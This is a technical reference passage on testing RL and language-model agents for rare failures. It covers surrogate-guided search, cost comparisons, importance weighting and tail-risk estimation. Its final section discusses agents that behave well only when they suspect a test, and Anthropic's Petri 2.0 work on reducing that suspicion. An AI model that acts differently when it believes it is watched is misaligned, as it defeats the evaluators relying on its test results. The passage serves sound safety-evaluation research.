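In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) compared several searches on the same three agents, which park a car, make a humanoid robot walk and drive a car around a track. Their program INDAGO, the predecessor of INDAGO-Nexus, trains its surrogate on the agent's training log, which records each environment and whether the agent failed there. They left out the earliest episodes, because an untrained agent fails almost everywhere.

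The researchers then used two kinds of search to find environments with a high predicted chance of failure. Hill climbing makes small changes to one environment and keeps the best result, while a genetic algorithm splices and mutates a population of environments. Each could start from random environments or recorded failures, and could change entries at random or pick the entry with the most influence on the prediction. The researchers compared these searches with random testing and with "sampling", which generates many random environments and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. Each method proposed 100 environments, and the experiment was repeated ten times, for 210,000 simulations in total.

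The table shows the driving agent's results for searches that started from recorded failures and changed the most influential entries. The researchers clustered the tracks where the agent failed and, separately, the paths it drove on those tracks.

| Method | Failures | Coverage, tracks | Entropy, tracks | Coverage, paths | Entropy, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 10% | 0.00 | 10% | 0.00 |
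| Sampling | 5 | 80% | 0.55 | 75% | 0.38 |
| Hill climbing | 11 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% | 0.87 |
| Genetic algorithm | 42 | 100% | 0.98 | 70% | 0.13 |

The genetic algorithm found by far the most failures, and the tracks varied widely, but the car nearly always failed in the same way. Hill climbing found about a quarter as many failures, but they included every kind. In the parking task, the genetic algorithm found 27 failures, while hill climbing and sampling found 13 each. No method found more than 4 failures with the humanoid.

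Rerunning the recorded failures produced 31 failures in the parking task, more than either search did. The best searches started from those same environments, so some of the failures they found were probably not new.

### Later comparisons

*DreamTest* deals with this problem by counting a failure only if its environment does not match a recorded one. It also reruns the logged environments with the finished agent. In the parking task, about 60% of the recorded failures did not recur, so a surrogate trained on the log learns partly from mistakes the agent no longer makes.

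Each method had 50 simulator runs, repeated ten times. The table shows the average number of new failures. The methods in the first two rows combine the predictions of ten surrogates, and the rows show results for whichever search worked best with them.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest's surrogate | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
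| Better of random testing and MDPFuzz | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

DreamTest's lead over the other surrogates in the humanoid task could be due to chance, but all the surrogates in the table found far more failures than the methods without a surrogate. No search method was best in every task. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest produced about 37 failures, but 33 were exact copies of recorded failures. Ranking 3,000 new candidates and running the top 50 worked much better.

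*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing different families. Its methods searched for places to put three obstacles on a track so that a self-driving car would crash. One method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to earlier results and uses it to look for the highest score. Here it searched for failures, whereas Bayesian experimental design searches for information. Another method, tree planning, grows a tree of environments by moving some of the obstacles and simulating only the part of the drive that the change affects.

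| Method | Environments tried before a crash | Simulated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree planning, no guidance | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree planning, best guidance | 89 | 4,524 |

Each figure is an average of only 20 searches, so the gap between random sampling and Bayesian optimisation could be due to chance. Unguided tree planning tried more environments than Bayesian optimisation but simulated fewer steps, because it reused parts of earlier runs.

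No known study compares all the families in this reference on one problem. Elimelech and colleagues did not include methods based on an archive, regret, expected information gain or a language model. Any ranking of the families must therefore combine results from different agents, tasks and measures.

### When random search keeps up

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) tested well-trained agents that failed in only 0.06% to 0.23% of random environments. They counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure, averaged over 20 searches. Their own method, Prior Random Testing, spreads tests evenly but starts with the settings a person expects to be hardest, such as a high starting speed.

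| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MAP-Elites | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

Random testing beat MAP-Elites, MDPFuzz and two other established methods on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, although most of the differences on Lunar Lander could be due to chance. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so rewards can't guide a search toward failures. In Mountain Car, environments with low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz found a failure quickly. Prior Random Testing needed more tests than MDPFuzz there, partly because the researchers' guess about the hardest settings was slightly wrong, but it took less computing time.

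Random testing looks worse when methods are compared by total failures, because a search can look for more failures near the first one. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) gave each method 5,000 tests. Random testing tied with MDPFuzz on Lunar Lander and found fewer failures in the other six tasks, including Cart Pole. The study also tested MDPFuzz without the part that measures how unfamiliar a sequence of states is. This simpler version found at least as many failures as the full version in every task, and the full version took more than twice as long in all but one.

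Noise can also cancel the advantage of a directed search. *CADAQUES* (2026) studied how to choose scientific experiments, not agent tests, and found no evidence that Bayesian optimisation beat random search with a small, noisy budget. Random search failed once, while a strategy that narrowed its search as the budget ran down failed in five of ten attempts, mostly because a result that looked good by chance drew it to the wrong place.

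Guided search can outperform random search even on a small budget. *Where World Models Break* (2026) looked for inputs that cause large errors in learned simulators. With 64 queries, random search reached the target in 10.9% of attempts and Bayesian optimisation in 40.6%. Tree search likewise found near-collisions between aircraft where plain Monte Carlo found none.

### What a test costs

The total cost of a search is roughly

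set-up + candidates × (generation + validation) + rollouts × (running + scoring) + records read × human review

Generation is often the smallest expense, at about eight cents per environment in ClawEnvKit, but validation can be slow. In DreamTest's driving task, hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours because it kept failing to build a valid road, while ranking random candidates took about half an hour.

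Running a language-model agent is usually a large part of the total cost. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of that leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

Costs vary widely between tasks and models. According to June 2026 figures in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun et al., 2026), a task in the programming benchmark Commit0 cost about $12.50 with Claude 5 and $1.20 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A task in GAIA, another benchmark, cost about $0.74 with GPT-5.5. Published costs can also be misleading. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found that they differed from estimates based on token counts by a factor of up to 11.7, so testers should measure the cost of a few of their own rollouts before choosing a method.

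Agents now work on tasks that would take a skilled person many hours, which raises the price further. Every step needs at least one call to the model, which usually processes the whole history again each time. Without caching, doubling the number of steps therefore roughly quadruples the amount of text processed.

This invented example shows how the price of a rollout affects the choice of method. A tester is looking for a behaviour that appears in one in a thousand random environments. Generating and checking an environment costs 2 cents, scoring a record costs 3 cents, and having a person read a record costs $5.

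Random sampling needs 3,000 rollouts. A quality-diversity search needs 800, plus $500 of work to choose descriptors and write mutations. With both methods, a person reads the 2% of records that the scoring program flags. A model-guided search rates 10,000 candidates with a surrogate or simulated agents, which cost $4,000 to build. It then runs the best 50, and a person reads all 50 records.

| | Random sampling | Quality-diversity search | Model-guided search |
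|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $0 | $500 | $4,000 |
| Generation and validation | $60 | $16 | $200 |
| Scoring | $90 | $24 | $1.50 |
| Human review | $300 | $80 | $250 |
| Total if a rollout costs 5 cents | $600 | $660 | $4,454 |
| Total if a rollout costs $30 | $90,450 | $24,620 | $5,952 |

With these figures, random sampling is cheapest when a rollout costs less than about 8 cents, quality-diversity search is cheapest between about 8 cents and $5, and model-guided search is cheapest above that. The real prices above fall on both sides of $5. Model-guided search is also the riskiest, because all 50 rollouts may miss the behaviour if the model is wrong.

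### Ways to save

A surrogate can save rollouts by discarding unpromising candidates even if it isn't very accurate. INDAGO's surrogate was right only 24% of the time when it predicted a failure in the parking task, but failures were so rare that this was still a great help. It also missed 83% of the failures in the test data, so a search that relies on it may overlook whole kinds of failure.

DreamTest's surrogate is more accurate partly because it predicts the whole episode. Without this step, its score for ranking failures fell by more than half in the driving task but barely changed for the humanoid, whose starting posture largely determines whether it falls. Training the ten surrogates for the driving task takes about ten hours. Both programs need the agent's training log, which an outside tester rarely has.

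Early stopping shortens each rollout and adaptive selection reduces the number of tasks, so testers can combine them. Shi and colleagues trained two classifiers on earlier agents' runs, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Their program stops a new run when either classifier is confident enough. In one 45-step run, the agent made the correct fix at step 23 and spent the remaining steps testing it.

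On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the program stopped about 35% of runs early and avoided 26% of all steps. Its predictions were 95% accurate, and agents' measured success rates changed by 1.1 percentage points on average. Stopping early works well for measuring pass rates but is risky when testing dispositions, because the agent might have done something revealing in the skipped steps.

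Testers can also use one rollout for several hypotheses instead of running the agent separately for each pair. They can reuse simulated rollouts as well by reweighting them. If a rollout simulated under one hypothesis has probability 0.02 under that hypothesis and 0.01 under another, it counts half as much when estimating the second. The weights become extreme when the hypotheses predict very different behaviour, so reuse works worst in the most discriminating environments. Amortised design also saves computation.

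Several rollouts can share the same opening. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a program that returns to points in finished conversations and continues from them with a different reply from the simulated user. In one cost estimate, it adds 12 branches to 10 complete runs of each task. Choosing the branches and writing the new replies accounts for well under 1% of the total cost. Branches from the same run are not independent, so they are better for finding errors than for estimating how common errors are.

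Running tests in parallel saves time but not money. Kapoor and Stroebl reduced an evaluation from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines. With 100 machines, 1,000 one-hour rollouts take 10 hours if the tester chooses all the environments in advance. A search that waits for each result before choosing the next environment takes about six weeks to run the same number.

Tree search and adaptive selection normally wait in this way. They can choose environments in batches, but then they cannot use the result from one environment to choose another in the same batch. A tester can also run separate tree searches from different starting situations at the same time. MAP-Elites loses less from batching because it picks stored environments at random.

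### The families side by side

The rollout counts in this table come from the experiments described so far, many of which used fast simulators. They are not minimum requirements.

| Family | Needed beforehand | Typical rollouts | Parallel running | Main coverage | Evidence for use in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from a generator | A generator and a validity check | About 3,000 for a one-in-a-thousand behaviour | Very easy | Parameters | Strong for averages, weak for rare behaviour |
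| Bayesian experimental design | Hypotheses and a simulated agent for each | Tens, plus thousands of simulated ones | Easy for simulations, harder for real runs chosen in sequence | Hypotheses | Mostly from simulated agents |
| Adaptive selection | Many earlier agents' results on the same tasks | 10 to 500 | Limited | Levels of ability | Good for ranking models, though fixed subsets sometimes do as well |
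| Monte Carlo tree search | A score, and usually a way to return to earlier points in a run | 1,000 to 5,000 per search | Limited within a search | Failures, often of few kinds | Good in aircraft and driving simulators, limited for language-model agents |
| Quality-diversity search | A score and descriptors | 3,000 to over a million | Easy in batches | Behaviours or parameters, as the descriptors define them | Several comparisons, with mixed results |
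| Unsupervised environment design | A way to estimate regret | About 100,000 for a test on the worst levels | Easy | Difficult but solvable environments | Strong for training, mostly indirect for testing |
| Generation by language models | A description of the behaviour and usually a judge model | 50 to several thousand | Easy if the scenarios are written in advance | Varied situations, but hard to measure | Moderate, and dependent on the judge |

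## What the results of a searched test can show

A directed search favors environments where failures are likely, so the share of failures among its tests depends on both the search and the agent. An agent that fails in 40 of 100 searched environments might fail in 40% of the situations it meets in use, or in one in ten thousand. The plain average from random sampling is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but random sampling seldom reaches rare failures. To find rare failures and still get an unbiased estimate, a tester has to know how likely the search was to choose each environment and correct for it.

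### Importance weighting

Let P(ξ) be the probability of meeting environment ξ in use, and f(ξ) the probability that the agent fails there. The failure rate in use is

p = Σ P(ξ) f(ξ)

Suppose the tester draws environments with different probabilities, Q(ξ). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(ξ) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ Q(ξ) × [P(ξ)/Q(ξ)] × f(ξ)

This is an average over environments drawn from Q, in which a failure counts as P(ξ)/Q(ξ) instead of 1. The ratio is called the importance weight, w. If cᵢ is 1 when test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is

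p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ cᵢ

For example, suppose an agent always fails in a region of Ξ that has a probability of 0.0004 in use, and never fails elsewhere. A search draws from that region 40% of the time, so the agent fails about 40 of 100 tests. Each failure has a weight of 0.0004/0.4, or 0.001, so the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.001/100 = 0.0004, which is the true rate. Random sampling would need about 100,000 tests to produce 40 failures.

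The estimate is right on average only if Q is above zero wherever the agent can fail in use. If Q is above zero but tiny, the estimate from a single set of tests can still be far off. Suppose the agent also fails in a second region, which has a probability of 0.001 in use but which the search picks only once in 100,000 draws. The true failure rate is then 0.0014. A set of 100 tests has a 99.9% chance of missing the second region, which leaves the estimate near 0.0004. In the other 0.1% of cases, a single failure with a weight of 100 pushes the estimate to about 1. Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, warn that such estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

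Testers can cap the weights at 1/ε by drawing a fixed share ε of the tests from P itself. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture. With ε = 0.1, the weight in the second region falls from 100 to about 9, but 100 tests would still miss the region about 99% of the time. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly keeps some probability on every candidate when using a learned risk score to choose scenes for robots. It uses the weighted estimate only where the sampling probabilities were recorded.

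When an environment unfolds over many steps, its total weight is the product of the weights at each step. A weight of 1.1 at each of 50 steps gives a total weight of about 117, so long rollouts make the estimate less stable.

### Searches without sampling probabilities

Adaptive stress testing records how likely each event is in use, which gives P, but it doesn't give a usable Q, the probability that the search would reach a given environment. UCT always takes the branch with the highest score, and the scores depend on every earlier result, so to calculate Q the tester would have to average over all the ways the search could have gone.

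Archives have a similar problem. A tester who knows the current archive and the mutation rule could sometimes calculate the chance that a particular environment comes next. But a single mutation of a stored environment has little or no chance of producing most other environments, and the finished archive holds only the highest-scoring environment in each cell.

If the agent and the simulator are deterministic and the events are discrete, the tester can still add up the probabilities that the distinct failures found will occur in use. The total is a lower bound on the failure rate.

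For a full estimate, the tester can first search for failures, use them to build a fixed distribution Q, and then draw new tests from Q. Lipkis and Agogino use no weights. They start from a likely failure found by stress testing, make random changes to its events, and accept or reject each change so that failures eventually appear in proportion to their probability in use. A second calculation estimates the failure rate by moving gradually from ordinary runs to failing ones. They have tried this on only two simple problems.

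All these methods also need the distribution P. Engineers can estimate it for aircraft encounters from radar data, but nobody has a comparable distribution for what users will ask of a language-model agent. Any estimate these methods produce for such an agent therefore applies only to the reference distribution the tester chose.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

A good Q concentrates on environments where the agent is likely to fail, but these are hard to identify when the agent almost never fails. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, addressed this by using data from weaker versions of the same agent. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid trained to stay standing, fell about once in 110,000 rollouts. Earlier versions had fallen far more often during training, so the researchers trained a network on data from those versions to predict the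 probability of failure, f, from the starting position.

To find a failure, the program draws many random starting positions and runs the agent in the one with the highest prediction. To estimate the failure rate, it accepts each random position with probability √f and calculates

p̂ = Z × (1/n) Σ cᵢ/√f(ξᵢ)

Z is the average of √f over ordinary random positions. The square root minimises the variance when f is accurate and the result of a rollout is partly random. The overall scale of the predictions doesn't matter, because if the network doubles every probability, Z rises by a factor of √2 and each term in the sum falls by the same factor. So a predictor trained on weaker agents can work even though it predicts too many failures.

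The table gives the median number of rollouts needed to find one failure across five agents, and the number needed to estimate the true rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding a failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

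In the median case, finding a failure with the predictor took 198 times fewer rollouts in driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took only 14 and 34 times fewer, because a good estimate has to include every common kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

The method relies on weaker versions of the agent failing in similar ways to the final one. If the final agent has a new weakness, the predictor may give it a low probability, and the estimated failure rate will then usually be too low. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using their result if they find several failures. This at most doubles the number of rollouts.

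In 2026, researchers adapted the idea to language models. Most of this work keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often the model's own randomness leads to a failure, so it measures f(ξ) for one environment rather than the average over Ξ. Testing with only a few samples can easily miss these failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. The model gave a harmful response to 1.6% of them when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful response to 74% when sampled 10,000 times per request.

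To estimate how often a model would give harmful answers, researchers altered its internal activity to make such answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is of little use for predicting others.

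In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train the unsafe version by changing the model's weights. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. But the models were small, and the events in that comparison were mostly simple, such as the appearance of a particular token. The error was also still large. With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for an average event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

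Other methods extrapolate instead of weighting. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version, measure the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extend the trend back to the original model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, need only one such blend, because they also use the token probabilities of the sampled failures to estimate how quickly the rate changes with the blend. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 labelled rollouts were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

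A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post shows that the old condition still applies. Suppose a model calls users "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million, while the less safe version uses "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Extrapolation would then estimate the rate of insults at one in a million, about 11 times too low. These methods also need the models' token probabilities, which outside testers often can't get.

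### Faults in the agent and faults in the environment

An accurate failure rate can still mislead if some failures are not the agent's fault. AIProbe's planner found no safe solution for about 6,800 of 10,000 Lava tasks. Finding a solution proves that a task was possible, but finding none is harder to interpret.

The planner estimates how many actions separate the current state from the goal, tries random sequences of about that length, and backs up when it reaches an unsafe state. Its failure to find a solution does not prove that none exists. Mehta and colleagues say that a breadth-first search, which tries every sequence in order of length, then confirms that the task is impossible. In Lava, the two searches agreed on how many tasks were impossible. In Flappy Bird, the planner classified 817 tasks as impossible within its time limit, but breadth-first search on its own proved this for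 only 20 and timed out on 8,569. The other tasks that the planner classified as impossible are better treated as undecided.

A planner may also find a solution that the agent could not. The planner can try an action in the simulator, see the result and undo it, while the agent has one attempt and may see only part of the scene. For example, in the maze with two identical corridors, the planner would always find the goal, but no agent could reliably find it on the first try.

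For language-model agents, where no such planner exists, testers have to rely on recorded solutions or other agents' successes.

Even a failure that is clearly the agent's may have several explanations. Mehta and colleagues built one faulty Lava agent that could not tell which squares held lava and another whose reward gave it no reason to avoid them. Each failed an average of 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks. To distinguish the two faults, a tester would need an environment where the agents behave differently.

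### When a search finds nothing

Finding no failures is strong evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has some dangerous tendency, and the search would detect it with probability s. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the agent has the tendency falls to

(1 − s)/(2 − s)

With s = 0.9, this is 9%. With s = 0.3, it is 41%, so the search has changed little.

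The value of s depends on the generator and the budget. It is zero for any behaviour that appears only outside Ξ, however long the search runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once, random testing needed over 300,000 rollouts, more than the agent's entire training. A directed search can also miss failures because of where it looks. Uesato and colleagues reran all the starting positions where the agent had failed during training. For one humanoid agent, this found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those positions but could still fall from others.

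Independent random tests let the tester put an upper limit on the failure rate even when they find no failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite an anti-scheming study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading in 2,800 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the 95% upper limit is about 0.1%, which would still allow about 1,000 cases in a million uses. A directed search that finds no failures doesn't provide such a limit unless the tester knows the search's sampling probabilities.

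Near misses are more informative than a count of zero failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) score each test prompt by how likely it is to produce the behaviour. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts above each score, fit a line, and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use. But this assumes that the test set contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst behaviour. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a failure caused by one prompt in a hundred million. A million test prompts would probably not include such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about 100. In their experiment on real prompts marked as toxic, the forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tested.

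### Planted traits and held-out environments

Testers can estimate s by giving copies of an agent a known trait and counting how often the search finds it. Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom this way with ten traits induced by prompts. The estimate is imprecise when few copies are tested. If a search finds the trait in all five altered copies, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%.

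The faulty agents that Mehta and colleagues built provide another such check. The table shows how many solvable tasks each version failed.

| Simulator | Original agent | Missing information | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 |
| Three agents sharing landmarks | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 |
| Flappy Bird | 268 | 833 | 776 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 263 | 120 | 125 |

In three simulators, the planted faults caused many more failures. In the aircraft simulator, they caused fewer, because the faulty agents flew faster and so avoided some collisions. A tester counting collisions would have judged them safer than the original. (The paper's totals for the original aircraft agent range from 54 to 483, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

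Planted traits, like Bloom's prompted traits, are usually easier to find than natural ones. A stricter check is to train agents to show the trait only under certain conditions, without telling the people running the search what those conditions are.

If testers adjust the generator, the scoring rule and the judge's instructions until the planted traits stand out, the final score partly reflects those adjustments. They should therefore fix all the settings, then measure detection on traits and environments that played no part in developing the search.

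Testing on new tasks matters even more if developers train the agent on the score. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned models to make forecasts of their worst failures more accurate, so better forecasts on the training tasks would have meant little. On new tasks, the forecasts' average squared error fell by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a gridworld with rare traps.

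Held-out environments from the same generator share its gaps, as CoinRun's did, so some of them should come from a different source.

### When the agent suspects a test

An agent may behave well because it is inclined to, or because it suspects that it is being tested. A tester can treat these explanations as rival hypotheses. Suppose an agent that is inclined to behave well breaks a rule in 2% of rollouts. A second agent, which behaves well only when it suspects a test, breaks the rule in 2% of rollouts when it is suspicious and 40% when it is not. In an artificial scenario that makes the second agent suspicious 95% of the time, the two agents break the rule at rates of 2% and about 4%. If the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, the expected information gain from one rollout is about 0.002 bits. In a realistic scenario that makes the second agent suspicious only 20% of the time, the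 rates are 2% and about 32%, and the expected gain is about 0.14 bits.

Search can make this problem worse, because it favours extreme environments, which often look artificial. A scenario that scores highly for temptation might give the agent unusual powers, no supervision and a conveniently placed secret. Suspicion can also raise the measured rate of bad behaviour if the agent takes the situation for fiction and plays along.

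In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make its scenarios more realistic in two ways. A language model now checks each message from the auditor before the tested model sees it, and sends it back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic's researchers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding specific names and places, removing wording that implied a lack of oversight, and making opportunities for bad behaviour subtler and having them appear later. They kept some suspicious features, such as conflicting goals, because the scenarios are meant to test them.

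The researchers measured how often models said in their reasoning that they were being tested. For Claude models, the median relative drop in this rate was 21.7% with the revised scenarios alone, 37.2% with the message check alone and 47.3% with both. A relative drop of 47.3% would lower a rate of 80% to about 42%, so many rollouts could still be affected. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall as well but has no firm evidence of how much.

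Greater realism also made some results harder to interpret. Several models took less initiative, apparently because they missed or ignored evidence now buried among ordinary documents. A tester could check whether the agent opened the relevant file before counting its inaction as good behaviour.

Anthropic found that Gemini 3 Pro said it was being tested notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though much less often than recent Claude models. A clean result can be much weaker evidence when a model often suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of rollouts and behaves differently when it does. Then 1,000 clean rollouts include only about 40 in which it suspected nothing, and the 95% upper limit on how often it misbehaves when unsuspecting is about 7%, instead of the 0.3% it would be if the model never suspected a test.
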